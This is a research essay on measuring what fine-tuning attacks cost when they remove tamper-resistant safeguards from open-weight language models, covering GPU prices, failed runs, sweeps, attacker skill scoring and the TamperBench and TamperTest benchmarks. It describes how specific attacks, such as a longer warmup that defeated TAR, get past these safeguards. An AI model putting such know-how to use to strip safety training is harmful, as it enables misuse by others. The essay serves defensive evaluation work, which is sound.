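A dollar figure needs a date because GPU rents change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that H200 rents rose by 160% from January to October 2026, and H100 rents by 35%. If the $184 bill had risen in line with H200 rents, the same attack would have cost about $71 in January, and the increase would not reflect any improvement in the safeguard. Rents for both chips were still rising at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

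The date alone isn't enough, since the three H100 prices above come from the same month and the highest is 64% above the lowest. S&P Global Energy, which launched daily price assessments for rented GPUs in late 2026, attributes such differences to the chip generation, provider, type of service and contract. It assesses on-demand service separately from interruptible service, where the provider can take the chip back at any time. An attacker who saves checkpoints can resume after an interruption.

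Someone who needs 34 GPU-hours has to pay the on-demand price, although long contracts can have low hourly rates. Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000* lists H200s in north-west China at 22.92 yuan per hour (about $3.30 at 7 yuan to the dollar), but only on a five-year contract for whole machines, with two months' rent in advance and two more as a deposit.

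### Why hours need named hardware

Wall-clock time is hard to interpret without the type and number of chips. Nvidia's older A100 has a peak of 312 trillion operations per second, less than a third of the H200's. At 40% utilization, the attack on the filtered models would take about 28 GPU-hours on A100s, compared with 9 on H200s. The cost might hardly change. Shanghai Metals Market gives an average price of 6.77 yuan per hour for A100s on monthly rental in eastern China, so the attack would cost 190 yuan, compared with 206 yuan on H200s at the five-year price. This comparison is rough because the contracts differ.

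Adding chips shortens the run without necessarily raising its cost. Each step of the attack used 16 sequences, so an attacker with 16 H200s could give each chip one sequence. At 40% utilization, the run would take about 33 minutes and still use 9 GPU-hours. But the chips would have to combine their gradients for 6.9 billion weights after every step, so utilization would probably fall and the cost would rise. To go much faster, the attacker would have to split individual sequences or the model across chips, and the 10,000 steps would still run one after another.

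Larger models take more time and memory. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the same 305 million tokens would take about 90 GPU-hours at 40% utilization, or $486 at Nebius's October price. At 10% utilization, it would take 360 GPU-hours and cost $1,940. Full fine-tuning at 16 bytes per parameter would need 1,120 gigabytes, practically all the memory of eight H200s. That would leave no room for intermediate results, so the attacker would need more chips or LoRA.

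### "Minutes" and "tens of dollars"

Casper and colleagues question whether tamper resistance can ever be a serious obstacle to misuse. They write that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, such attacks "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". They cite the filtered models as one example.

For those models, "minutes" is too low unless the attacker has many chips. On two H200s, the attack took 17 hours as reported (34 GPU-hours) and would take four and a half hours at 40% utilization (9 GPU-hours). The shorter run would cost tens of dollars at any of the October prices. The longer run would cost that little only at the lowest price in the table, and between $120 and $184 at the others. H200 rents were much lower at the start of 2026, when the longer run might well have cost less than $100.

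Other published attacks with thousands of steps cost far less than the remark suggests. Zloczower and colleagues used LoRA on models with up to 8 billion parameters, so the 13.8 million tokens of each attack took at most about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The table compares these attacks with the larger RepNoise attack, for which Qi and colleagues estimated the FLOPs, and with the attack on the filtered models, all at 40% utilization and the H100 transaction price of $2.74:

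| Attack | Steps | FLOPs | Time on one H100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, 10,000 harmful examples | 2,500 | 9.0 × 10¹⁶ | 4 minutes | $0.17 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 3,375 | up to 4.4 × 10¹⁷ | 19 minutes | $0.85 |
| Filtered models, full fine-tuning | 10,000 | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ | 9 hours | $24 |

The time column only compares the amount of work, because full fine-tuning of a model this size needs more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on a single H100. The two smaller attacks used small batches and probably ran at lower utilization, but even at 10% they would have cost $0.70 and $3.40. The attack on the filtered models took four times as many steps as the RepNoise attack but 140 times as much computation. "Thousands of steps" is therefore too vague to convert into minutes or dollars, though Casper and colleagues are right that the computing is cheap.

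### Costs that researchers have reported

Few papers on tampering state what an attack cost. The reported figures below come from neighbouring kinds of work as well, and they cover different things:

| Work | Model | Date | Reported cost | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning attack | 6.9 billion parameters | 2025 | about 17 hours on two H200s | One run or all four, perhaps with testing |
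| Pretraining | the same | 2025 | 15,632 GPU-hours on H100s | One full run, calculated from average speed |
| Pretraining | all of the team's models | 2025 | $476,000 | The contract for computing |
| Fine-tuning service, Dolly data | GPT-4o-mini | June 2025 | $37.95 | OpenAI's charge for one run |
| Fine-tuning service, Alpaca data | GPT-4o-mini | June 2025 | $17.42 | OpenAI's charge for one run |
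| Making WMDP | none | 2024 | over $200,000 | Datasets and evaluations |

O'Brien and colleagues report the first three figures themselves and cite another source for the last. The $476,000 is not a price per model or per GPU-hour, because the contract covered several runs.

The two service charges come from *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They are out of date and a poor guide to the cost of an attack. OpenAI didn't disclose the fine-tuning method or the chips, so nobody can convert the charges into GPU-hours. The log from one job records the creation of the new model 42 minutes after the job started, but the amount of computing this took is unknown without the hardware details. The resulting models were on average less harmful than the original, and the log also records a safety evaluation, which someone fine-tuning downloaded weights would not face.

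*Two to Tango* (2026) accounts for compute more carefully. It compares methods for selecting training data that keep a model safe during fine-tuning. It measures compute in GPU-hours, because wall-clock time depends on how many chips work in parallel, and reports selection and fine-tuning separately. It also states that these figures exclude testing and that some of the preparation can serve several runs. All the figures are multiples of an ordinary fine-tuning run, so converting them into dollars requires the GPU-hours of that run. An attacker's budget should include some testing, since the attacker has to find out which checkpoint works.

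### Beyond the rental bill

The marginal cost of an attack is what the attacker pays for one successful run once everything else is ready. The full cost also includes data, labour, failed runs and access to suitable chips. Failed runs multiply the rental bill, and an expert's time can easily cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attacks on Isambard, a British research supercomputer, so the $184 above is what an outsider would pay for the same work, not what the team paid.

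Extra steps add little to the full cost of an attack. At the reported pace, 1,000 steps took 3.4 GPU-hours, or $18 at Nebius's October price. Suppose an attacker spends $20,000 on data and labour before the first step. A safeguard that withstands 10,000 steps instead of 1,000 would then raise the total by less than 1%, from $20,018 to $20,184. A developer could truthfully say the safeguard withstands ten times as many steps, but this would hardly affect anyone's decision to attack. A safeguard that forces the attacker to obtain better data could raise the total much more.

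O'Brien and colleagues argue that their filter does this. They note that WMDP cost $200,000 and suggest that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. They expect genuinely hazardous material to be harder to assemble than WMDP, which is a fairly harmless stand-in.

The WMDP figure is weak evidence for this, because it covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, and test questions as well as training text. The biology text consists of scientific papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. Collecting the papers may have been a small part of the expense, and experts' work on the questions much of the rest. Researchers can also apply for a copy of the collection instead of making their own. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers. In the later one, Casper and colleagues are less confident and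 say it is unclear how much data holds attackers back.

The cost of an attacker's data depends on the safeguard. Suitable data costs almost nothing for an attack on refusal training or circuit breaking. It can be a real expense when the knowledge is missing from the weights, but an attacker need not spend more than the price of pretraining a comparable model on unfiltered web text, which requires no specialist dataset. For one of the 6.9-billion-parameter models, that would be about $43,000 at $2.74 per GPU-hour, or $70,000 at Nebius's October price. Even that expense would be unnecessary for these particular models, because the team has also published the unfiltered version. The limit is much higher for a large model that has no unfiltered equivalent, so the price of data could matter a great deal in that case.

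## How should failed attempts and the attacker's skill be counted?

Counting only the successful run understates the resources an attack takes whenever other runs fail first. The failures are easy to add if we know how often the attack works and whether the attacker already has good settings. Skill is harder to count because more compute can't always make up for a lack of it.

### The price of a success

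Suppose that each run succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier runs, and that the attacker stops after the first success. The attacker pays for one run and, with probability 1 − p, has to start over. The expected number of runs, E, therefore satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E

which gives E = 1/p. With p = 0.2 and $100 a run, the expected cost is $500.

Someone with exactly $500 can still run out of luck. At least one of k runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is only 67% for five runs. A 90% chance takes 11 runs, or $1,100. The table gives the number of runs for other cases:

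| Chance that one run succeeds | Expected runs | Runs for a 50% chance | Runs for a 90% chance | Runs for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 14 | 45 | 90 |

The $1,100 is the amount the attacker must have available. Most attackers would stop sooner, so average spending with a limit of 11 runs is about $457. Failures can also cost less than successes, because an attacker who watches the loss can abandon a run that is failing. If abandoning a failed run limits its cost to $20, the expected total falls from $500 to $100 + 4 × $20 = $180. The attacker also has to pay to test every finished run, including the bad ones.

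A handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of p. Qi and colleagues used five seeds per attack, which was enough to expose failures that a single run had missed. But one success in five is compatible with any p from about 0.5% to 72% (a 95% confidence interval), so the expected number of runs could be from 1.4 to about 200. A developer who sees five failures in five runs can rule out only values of p above 45% with the same confidence. To show that p is below 5%, the developer needs 59 runs, all failures.

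The formula also assumes that runs are independent, but a new seed doesn't help if the learning rate is bad. If half of all promising recipes work 40% of the time and the other half never work, a recipe picked at random succeeds on its first run 20% of the time, as before. But 11 runs of that recipe succeed at least once only 50% of the time, instead of 91%. A sensible attacker would change the settings after a few failures.

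The attacker also has to recognise a success. This is easy when the safeguard is refusal, because the tampered model either answers the question or doesn't. If the safeguard is that the model lacks the relevant knowledge, a tampered model may give fluent answers that are wrong, and an attacker who doesn't know the subject can't tell which of 11 checkpoints to trust. Further runs would give this attacker more checkpoints without making it easier to choose between them.

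### Charging for the whole sweep

In a sweep, the attacker runs many combinations of settings or seeds and keeps the best result. The attacker can't know which run will be best until all of them have finished, so the budget for the best result includes every run in the sweep. If a team tries 40 attacks of 1,000 steps each and reports only the best one, its budget was 40,000 steps.

A larger sweep also tends to produce a higher best score, even against the same safeguard. If the scores of individual runs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of five would average 0.83 and the best of 40 would average 0.98. Two safeguards are therefore comparable only if both were tested with sweeps of the same size.

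An attacker who copies the winning settings from a paper pays only for the last run, or for 1/p runs if the result also depended on the seed. For example, if researchers spend $200 on a sweep of $5 runs and publish the settings that worked, an attacker can reuse them for $5 per run. The $200 figure is still the right estimate for a safeguard that nobody has yet attacked in public, and for an attacker whose target differs so much from the published ones that the old settings no longer work.

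### Forty trials for each pair

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) ran large sweeps in *TamperBench*, testing nine attacks on 21 models. The models had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and five had extra defences. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, six on harmful examples and two on ordinary text from books to imitate accidental damage. The ninth, an embedding attack, leaves the weights unchanged and searches for input vectors that make the model answer harmful requests.

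Each fine-tuning attack drew on 1,350 examples with a batch size of 16, and each model-attack pair got 40 trials. A search program chose the settings for each trial based on earlier results. It varied the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, the number of training steps from 16 to 1,024, the schedule (constant or cosine), the conversation format and, in LoRA attacks, the rank. The data, batch size and optimizer stayed the same.

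If the six possible lengths came up equally often, a sweep of 40 trials took about 13,300 steps and processed 213,000 examples, counting repeats. That is more than the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models by either count, yet a paper that described only the winning trial would report 1,024 steps at most. (The settings also specify one epoch, which would end each run after about 85 steps, but in common training libraries a step limit overrides the number of epochs.)

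The whole sweep is still cheap. At 300 tokens per example, the training for 40 LoRA trials on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 2 hours on an H100 at 40% utilization, or $6 at the October 2026 transaction price. At 10% utilization, it would cost $24. Loading and testing the 40 altered models would cost extra, perhaps more than the training itself.

The search maximised harmfulness as scored by StrongREJECT. Hossain and colleagues then discarded every trial that lowered accuracy by more than 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and kept the most harmful of the rest. A run that removes the refusals but ruins the model therefore counts as a failure. Without this rule, the results would overstate how often an attack produces a useful model. In an earlier version of the study, the most harmful trial against one defended Llama-3 model reduced its accuracy from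 40% to zero.

The accuracy test had only 140 questions, so a score of 44% has a standard error of about 4 points. Some trials must have passed or failed the 10% rule by luck. The best of 40 noisy results also tends to be a lucky one, so an attacker or developer who wants a reliable figure should retest the winner on new questions.

For one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the team also checked whether a wider search would help, running 70 trials for each variant. Letting the program choose among three optimizers instead of always using AdamW made the search longer but did not improve on the best harmfulness score of about 0.63. Using 3,000 harmful examples instead of 64 raised the best score to about 0.7.

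The team did not run a sweep for the embedding attack because one run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. The compute for 40 fine-tuning trials would have covered five configurations of the attack, but the team tried only one. The attack did comparatively little damage to the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, possibly in part because it was tried only once.

### Average attack or worst attack

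In the earlier version, which used smaller or mostly harmless training sets for several attacks, at least one attack brought every model's harmfulness to about 0.68 or more. Results for Triplet, a defence that trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, show why a budget needs a separate entry for searching. Compared with the undefended model, Triplet lowered harmfulness by 0.25 on average across the malicious attacks, but by 0.01 in the worst case.

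Hossain and colleagues treat the average as a rough sign of how much computation an attacker might use trying different attacks and settings before one works. By that measure Triplet helps, because an attacker who picks a method blindly will fail more often. But an attacker who has read the results can start with the method that worked best. A defence like this helps almost entirely by making a working attack harder to find, and that benefit lasts only until someone publishes which attack works.

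Developers can run sweeps too. The team tuned two defences with 30 trials each. It scored each trial by how well the defended model withstood the same weakened attack, whose settings came from a search on the undefended model. This is a reasonable way to choose a defence's settings, but it would be a poor way to measure durability because a real attacker would run a new search on the finished model.

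### Scoring an attack in points

Evaluators of other secure products have long tried to include skill in a single score. Common Criteria is an international standard for testing the security of computer products, from operating systems to payment cards. Under Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the methodology for these tests, the evaluator records five things about each way of breaking the product:

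- elapsed time
- the attacker's expertise
- knowledge of the product's design
- window of opportunity, meaning how much access to the product the attack needs
- equipment

Each factor adds points to a total, which is the attack potential an attacker needs. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from the Swedish agency that certifies such products, lists the categories for the total: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

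A product claims resistance up to one of these categories. If it claims resistance to a Basic attacker and the evaluator finds an attack that a Basic attacker could carry out, the product fails. If the attack requires a more capable attacker, the product passes and the evaluator lists the weakness as a residual vulnerability. Developers of safeguards for open-weight models could easily copy this practice by stating the claimed budget in their paper and listing the attacks that succeeded above it, instead of averaging them with the failed attempts.

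GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, compares the general point scale with the one for smartcards. The smartcard scheme scores an attack twice, first for finding it and then for repeating it:

| Factor | General scale | Smartcards, finding the attack | Smartcards, repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) to 10 (over four months) |
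| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

On the general scale, the window of opportunity adds from 0 points for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access. Equipment has its own scale.

### One tampering attack, scored

Qi and colleagues defeated TAR with a longer warmup and a falling learning rate. On the general scale, their attack scores 0 for knowledge of the product, because the weights, paper and code were all public. It also scores 0 for window of opportunity, because the attacker can work on a private copy for as long as they like. These two factors can contribute up to 21 points for a locked-down product, but they contribute almost nothing for any open-weight model.

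The score for elapsed time depends on when counting starts. Someone who copies the schedule needs well under a week, which scores 1. If counting starts when researchers began to study TAR, the time might be months, and more than six months scores 19.

Expertise raises the same difficulty. A patient layman (0 points) might be able to run a fine-tuning script with a given schedule, or it might take someone who has trained models before. Working out why TAR seemed to resist attacks, and choosing a schedule that gets round it, takes an expert, or several (8 points). The evaluator must also decide whether a rented H100 is standard equipment. It probably is, since anyone with a credit card can rent one by the hour, but a rule written for laboratory instruments doesn't settle the question.

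Excluding equipment, the same attack scores from 1 to 27 points. Most of that range depends on whether the attacker has to discover the method or can look it up.

The smartcard scheme in Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) scores finding an attack and exploiting it separately, then adds the scores because both phases make up the complete attack. It also mentions the case in which someone has published a script online. If several experts needed more than four months to find the TAR attack, finding it scores 6 + 7 = 13. If a layman can repeat it in less than a day, repeating it scores 3. The total is 16, again excluding equipment and access.

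These two scores correspond to the two budgets for a sweep, one for the whole search and one for the last run. For open weights, it seems better to report them separately than to add them. The sum describes the first attacker's effort well but overstates the difficulty for later attackers, and once the method is public, the developer can't patch copies that have already been downloaded. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are also often hard to update, while connected devices often receive regular patches.

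The general scale has been adapted to new technologies before. EURO-MILS's *Addendum to CEM*, for example, suggests definitions and values of the five factors for systems that keep programs of different sensitivity apart on one machine. A version for open-weight models would need to define who counts as an expert in fine-tuning and which hardware is standard. It could drop the window of opportunity factor.

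### Describing the attacker instead

RAND, an American research organisation, describes the attacker instead. Its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five levels of operational capacity for people who might steal the weights of a closed model. Each level combines a number of people, their skill, the time they spend, a budget and any infrastructure they already have.

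The top level covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable state institutions. Each operation has about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, up to $1 billion, years to work, and access built up over decades. Opportunistic criminals seeking money are at the other end, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose head co-wrote the report. The report estimates how feasible each of 38 kinds of attack is for each category of attacker.

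A description like this avoids putting a dollar value on a year of experience. It also shows how little the cost of computing limits attackers in a tampering attack. The highest estimate for the attack on the filtered models is $184, which is about one five-millionth of the top level's budget and which a person with a modest income could also pay. An attacker at the top level would differ from that person in expertise and access to hazardous data.

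The levels don't fit tampering very well, because much of what they describe, such as intercepted communications, legal cover and insiders, is irrelevant once the weights are public. But the format can serve other purposes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same five capacities to protecting research ideas, with a new list of 44 kinds of attack. For tampering, a useful low level might be one person who has fine-tuned a model before and has public tools, two weeks and $1,000.

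### Wages, tiers or trials

The simplest way to include skill in a budget is to price it:

total cost = computing + data + expert-hours × hourly wage

If the attack on the filtered models also took 40 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, labour would add $4,000 to a computing bill of at most $184. A single dollar total is easy to compare with others.

But stating skill as a wage assumes there is a market for it. A skilled attacker who works alone pays no wage, and an unskilled one may not find anyone willing to help at an ordinary rate. Hiring someone for a plainly criminal purpose also risks exposure, which the wage doesn't include. An attacker also can't replace an hour of an expert's work with a fixed number of hours from a beginner, who might never think of changing the warmup.

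Stating a skill tier beside the compute budget avoids these conversions. A claim might then be that a safeguard resists people who can run published fine-tuning code and spend up to $1,000 on compute, including failed runs. Safes are rated similarly, by the class of tools they resist and for how many minutes. The drawback is that some claims can't be ranked. If one safeguard resists an expert with $100 and another resists a beginner with $10,000, neither claim implies the other, and which safeguard is better depends on who is likely to attack.

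Both methods rely on someone's opinion of how much skill an attack needs, whereas a trial would measure it. A developer could recruit people at each tier, give them the weights, a fixed amount of computing and a deadline, and record how many succeed and what resources they use. A second group with the same skills should attack the undefended model, since some people will fail because of trouble with the software rather than the safeguard. The goal can be a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, which removes the main ethical objection.

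Such a trial would be slow and expensive. Paying 20 people $100 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $80,000, before adding the second group and the computing. Even if all 20 failed, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 14% of similar people would succeed with the tools available at the time. A trial is probably worth the money only for a model whose misuse could do serious damage. For ordinary papers, stating a skill tier and logging the hours the team spent on its own attacks would cost very little and would already be an improvement.

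None of the main durability studies by Tamirisa, Qi, O'Brien, Zloczower or Hossain and their colleagues states the attacker's budget in expert-hours, specifies a skill tier alongside the compute, or compares attackers of different skill. O'Brien and colleagues come closest to discussing skill when they suggest that assembling good data would take considerable help from experts, but they don't measure that help. The closest numerical measure is the average over attacks in *TamperBench*, which reflects how hard it is to find a good attack, but it is measured in harmfulness and can't be converted into hours or dollars.

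### Does expertise still keep anyone out?

All of these measures assume that expertise is scarce, but published tools make it less so. Hossain and colleagues released the program behind their sweeps. Given a model and a number of trials, it picks settings, trains, tests harmfulness and general ability, and keeps a record. There are good reasons to release it, since developers need strong tests, but it also lets people run these attacks without the small skill of choosing a learning rate.

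Common Criteria requires evaluators to search public sources for known weaknesses, because information and sophisticated tools on the internet can substantially increase what a given attacker can do. An expertise score, like a GPU price, is therefore valid only as of a certain date, and the score can only fall as tools spread.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs on their own, could also reduce the skill an attacker needs. AI companies are trying to build models that can do AI research, and fine-tuning someone else's model is a fairly routine part of that work. If an agent can read the paper behind a safeguard, set up the training, work out why a run failed and try again, an unskilled attacker can rely on it for the missing expertise. The cost of the attack is then mostly the price of computing, including the computing the agent uses, and that price was already low.

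*TamperBench* supports only part of this argument, because its search program can do much less than an agent. The program varies four or five settings that people chose in advance. The warmup is not one of them, so the program could not have found the change that reliably defeated TAR, however many trials it ran. This may be one reason why TAR did comparatively well in the benchmark. One automatic judge scored its harmfulness at 0.41 on average over the malicious attacks, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Another reason is that TAR had made the model less capable, and a less capable model writes less useful harmful answers. To test the stronger claim, someone would have to give an agent the weights and a goal but no list of settings.

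The same study gives evidence that written instructions don't transfer all the skill involved. The team rebuilt seven published defences and often had to depart from the published method. One paper called for 50 epochs, which made the model forget much of what it knew, so the team used five. For another defence, they multiplied the learning rate by 40 because the published rate had little effect. A third defence showed no benefit in their tests, even with its developers' own code. The team were specialists with access to the papers, and an amateur attacker would meet similar problems and know less about how to fix them.

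This tacit skill is probably a weaker barrier than it sounds, because some of it is easy to pass on. RAND observes that know-how about AI resides partly in people's expertise, but that a brief conversation can be enough to share some of it. A useful tip can be as short as "use a longer warmup". Experience matters most for the first person to attack a new safeguard, and for judging whether the altered model's answers are correct. Once a working attack is public, repeating it may take little more than the ability to follow instructions, so a developer who counts on the attacker's ignorance should say how long they expect it to last.

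## What must a durability claim state to be comparable with another?

Two durability claims are comparable if both state which attacks the developers ran, what resources those attacks used, what would have counted as success, and how a reference model performed under the same attacks. Without these details, "resists 10,000 steps" means only that some unspecified attacks had not succeeded by step 10,000.

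### What a failed attack shows

An attack that succeeds for $50 puts an upper bound of $50 on the cost of breaking a safeguard, but an attack that fails after $50 doesn't put a lower bound on that cost. The cheapest successful attack might cost $5,000, or it might cost 50 cents and use a learning rate that nobody tried.

For example, its developers reported that attacks of up to 5,000 steps failed against TAR, but Qi and colleagues later broke it in 1,000 steps with a different schedule.

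O'Brien and colleagues describe the same limit in terms of harm, writing that tests like theirs offer only "a lower bound for the worst possible case behavior". If the best attack testers find raises a model's score on hazardous biology to 40%, a better attack with the same budget might raise it further. The worst case is therefore at least 40%, and the budget needed to reach 40% is at most what the testers used.

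A real lower bound on the budget an attacker needs would require a proof that no attack within that budget succeeds, and no safeguard described so far has one. Cipher designers mostly lack such proofs too. They trust a cipher because capable people have tried for years to break it and failed, so it matters a lot who tried and how hard.

Tamirisa and colleagues propose measuring progress by the number and strength of the attacks a safeguard withstands. They settled on many of their test attacks early in the project and added others after finding attacks that broke intermediate versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but it makes the final test less independent. The developers had already changed TAR in response to some of the attacks, so a new attack would be a harder test.

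### Curves instead of single numbers

A result at a single budget doesn't show whether a safeguard held up to that point or was already failing. Zloczower and colleagues plot harmfulness and general ability against the number of tokens the attacker has trained on, and call these plots cost curves. Each plot includes the undefended model under the same attack, so a reader can see whether the defence delayed the attack, limited its harm, or made the model less capable as the attack went on.

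To compare curves from different papers, readers need a common rule for getting a cost from them. Let H(b) be the highest harmfulness that any tested attack reached with a budget of at most b, counting only models whose general ability stayed above some floor. H(b) never falls as b grows, because an attacker with a larger budget can still run the cheaper attack and stop. The cost of reaching a threshold τ, written C(τ), is the smallest b at which H(b) is at least τ. The cost ratio is then

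R(τ) = C_defended(τ) / C_undefended(τ)

Suppose a developer attacks an 8-billion-parameter chat model with and without a defence, and gets these invented results:

| Tokens processed | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: general ability | Defended: harmfulness | Defended: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 million | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 million | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
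| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 2 million | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 4 million | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 8 million | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

With a threshold of 0.20 and no floor on general ability, the defense raises the tokens an attacker needs from 0.25 million to 4 million, a ratio of 16. With a threshold of 0.50, the ratio is 8. If the developer also requires a general ability of at least 0.50, the last attack on the defended model no longer counts as a success, and the developer can report only that no tested attack with up to 8 million tokens succeeded. A developer who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can pick the most favorable ratio, so it is better to set the threshold beforehand and publish the whole curve.

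The floor should be an absolute score, not a percentage of the defended model's score at release. Some defences weaken a model before any attack, as VAA did with Zephyr, so an attacker could keep 95% of that score and still have a weak model.

A durability claim must also state the absolute cost alongside the ratio. If the invented attacks used LoRA at 40% utilization, 1 million tokens would cost about 6 cents at the October 2026 transaction price for an H100, and 8 million would cost about 50 cents. The defence makes the attack eight times as expensive, but it adds less than 50 cents, which no attacker would notice.

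### A ratio of two upper bounds

Both attack budgets in the ratio are upper bounds, because someone may yet find an attack on either model that needs a smaller one. The ratio could therefore be too high or too low. If a developer tunes the attack on the undefended model and reuses the settings on the defended one, the defence will tend to look better than it is. If outsiders then spend a year looking for better attacks on the defended model only, the ratio may come out too low. The fairest method is to tune the attack separately for each model, with the same effort.

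Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this for models with up to 1.03 billion parameters. They removed medical documents from the training text. Then, once every 50 pretraining steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. Their attack fine-tuned each model on papers from PubMed until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered text did. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that got there with the fewest tokens. These are the averages over three seeds for the largest models:

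| Safeguard | Tokens needed | Ratio to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The last figure is a ratio to a filtered model. An undefended model can't be the reference here because the threshold is its own loss, which it reaches with no fine-tuning, so the ratio would divide by zero. This happens whenever the attacker's goal is to restore what a safeguard removed, and the developer then has to choose another reference. Suppression takes 14 times as much fine-tuning to undo when the reference is RMU, and 9 times as much when it is token filtering.

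A curve adds something here too. Glarou and Jaggi continued some attacks to 0.08% of the pretraining tokens, or about eight times as far as the last row of the table. On medical benchmark questions, the suppressed model and the token-filtered one ended up about level. The ninefold advantage was in predicting PubMed papers, and it tells us little about how the two models compare after a longer attack on a different test. (These longer curves each come from a single seed.)

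Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that the budgets are small in absolute terms. By the 6 × N × D rule, 2.09 million tokens take about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs on their largest model. An H100 at 40% utilization would finish in 33 seconds and cost 2.5 cents. The trend is more interesting than the price. The ratio to filtering rose from 3 at 113 million parameters to 20 at 1.03 billion. It is unknown whether the ratio keeps rising. The last point also isn't strictly comparable with the others, because Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model.

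### Does doubling the budget help?

Zloczower and colleagues took the doubling check from a 2019 guide by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues to testing image classifiers and similar models against adversarial examples. They report that the guide also recommends plotting attack success against the number of iterations, and warns that an attacker who can run 100 iterations can nearly always run 1,000.

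Doubling the length of an attack to see whether it does better is a weaker check for fine-tuning than for attacks on images. Someone attacking an image classifier is usually allowed to change each image only slightly, so the search space is limited and success tends to level off as the attack exhausts it. An attacker with open weights can change them by any amount. With enough suitable data, training will eventually undo any safeguard, so a plateau may be temporary. In five tests of TAR, for example, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps before the runs diverged, so doubling the attack from 200 steps to 400 would not have revealed the change.

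A developer should therefore double the budget several times and report the largest budget tested. Each length needs its own run, because the learning-rate schedule should fit the planned length. Runs of 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps add up to 15,500 steps, less than twice the longest run. If attack success is still rising at the last doubling, the developer should say so.

The developer should also decide whether to double the number of epochs or the number of unique examples. Extra epochs add training but no new text, so doubling the unique examples would be a separate check, and perhaps the more important one when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

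### TamperTest's integral

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, reduce the whole curve to one number. (TamperTest is a different benchmark from TamperBench.) They fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it at the start and after every 100 steps. Safety is 1 minus accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is

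TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

where t is the current step and T is the length of the attack. A model with a safety of 0.6 and a capability of 0.6 throughout would have a product of 0.36 at every step. The published scores lie between 0.145 and 0.358, so they must be averages over the attack. The raw integrals would be 500 times as large.

Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the two quantities so that a model can't score well by becoming useless. They integrate over the attack instead of testing only at the end because a model that stays safe for 400 steps before collapsing is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

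The integral is still taken over steps. Within the benchmark, replacing steps with tokens would hardly change the averages, because every attack uses a batch size of 8 and a context length of 2,048 tokens. Steps become a problem when someone uses other settings. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the batch size for Llama 3.1, its score fell from 0.314 to 0.292, although the attack used at most half as much text.

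Changing the batch size has a small effect compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but that effect is more than four times the gap in the closest comparison. A Llama 3 model defended with latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations while it learns, scored 0.321, and the undefended model scored 0.316. The undefended model is also a different release, Llama 3.1. Each test has only 100 questions, so an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. These scores therefore don't show whether the defence helped.

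The ranking also mixes tamper resistance with the models' initial abilities. The top-ranked model, Phi-3-mini, had no defence against tampering. A model that does well on general questions and poorly on biology starts with a high score, and it keeps that score if 500 steps improve its biology answers only slightly. Comparing each defended model with its own undefended version would remove much of this effect.

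TAR came last because it had lost most of its general ability, averaging 14% on the general tests. Its average safety was 0.917, which means it answered only 8% of the biology questions correctly, while guessing would give 25%. The model probably often failed to produce a readable answer, which the formula counts as safety. The low capability score then lowers the product, as Dahlgren and Muhamed intended.

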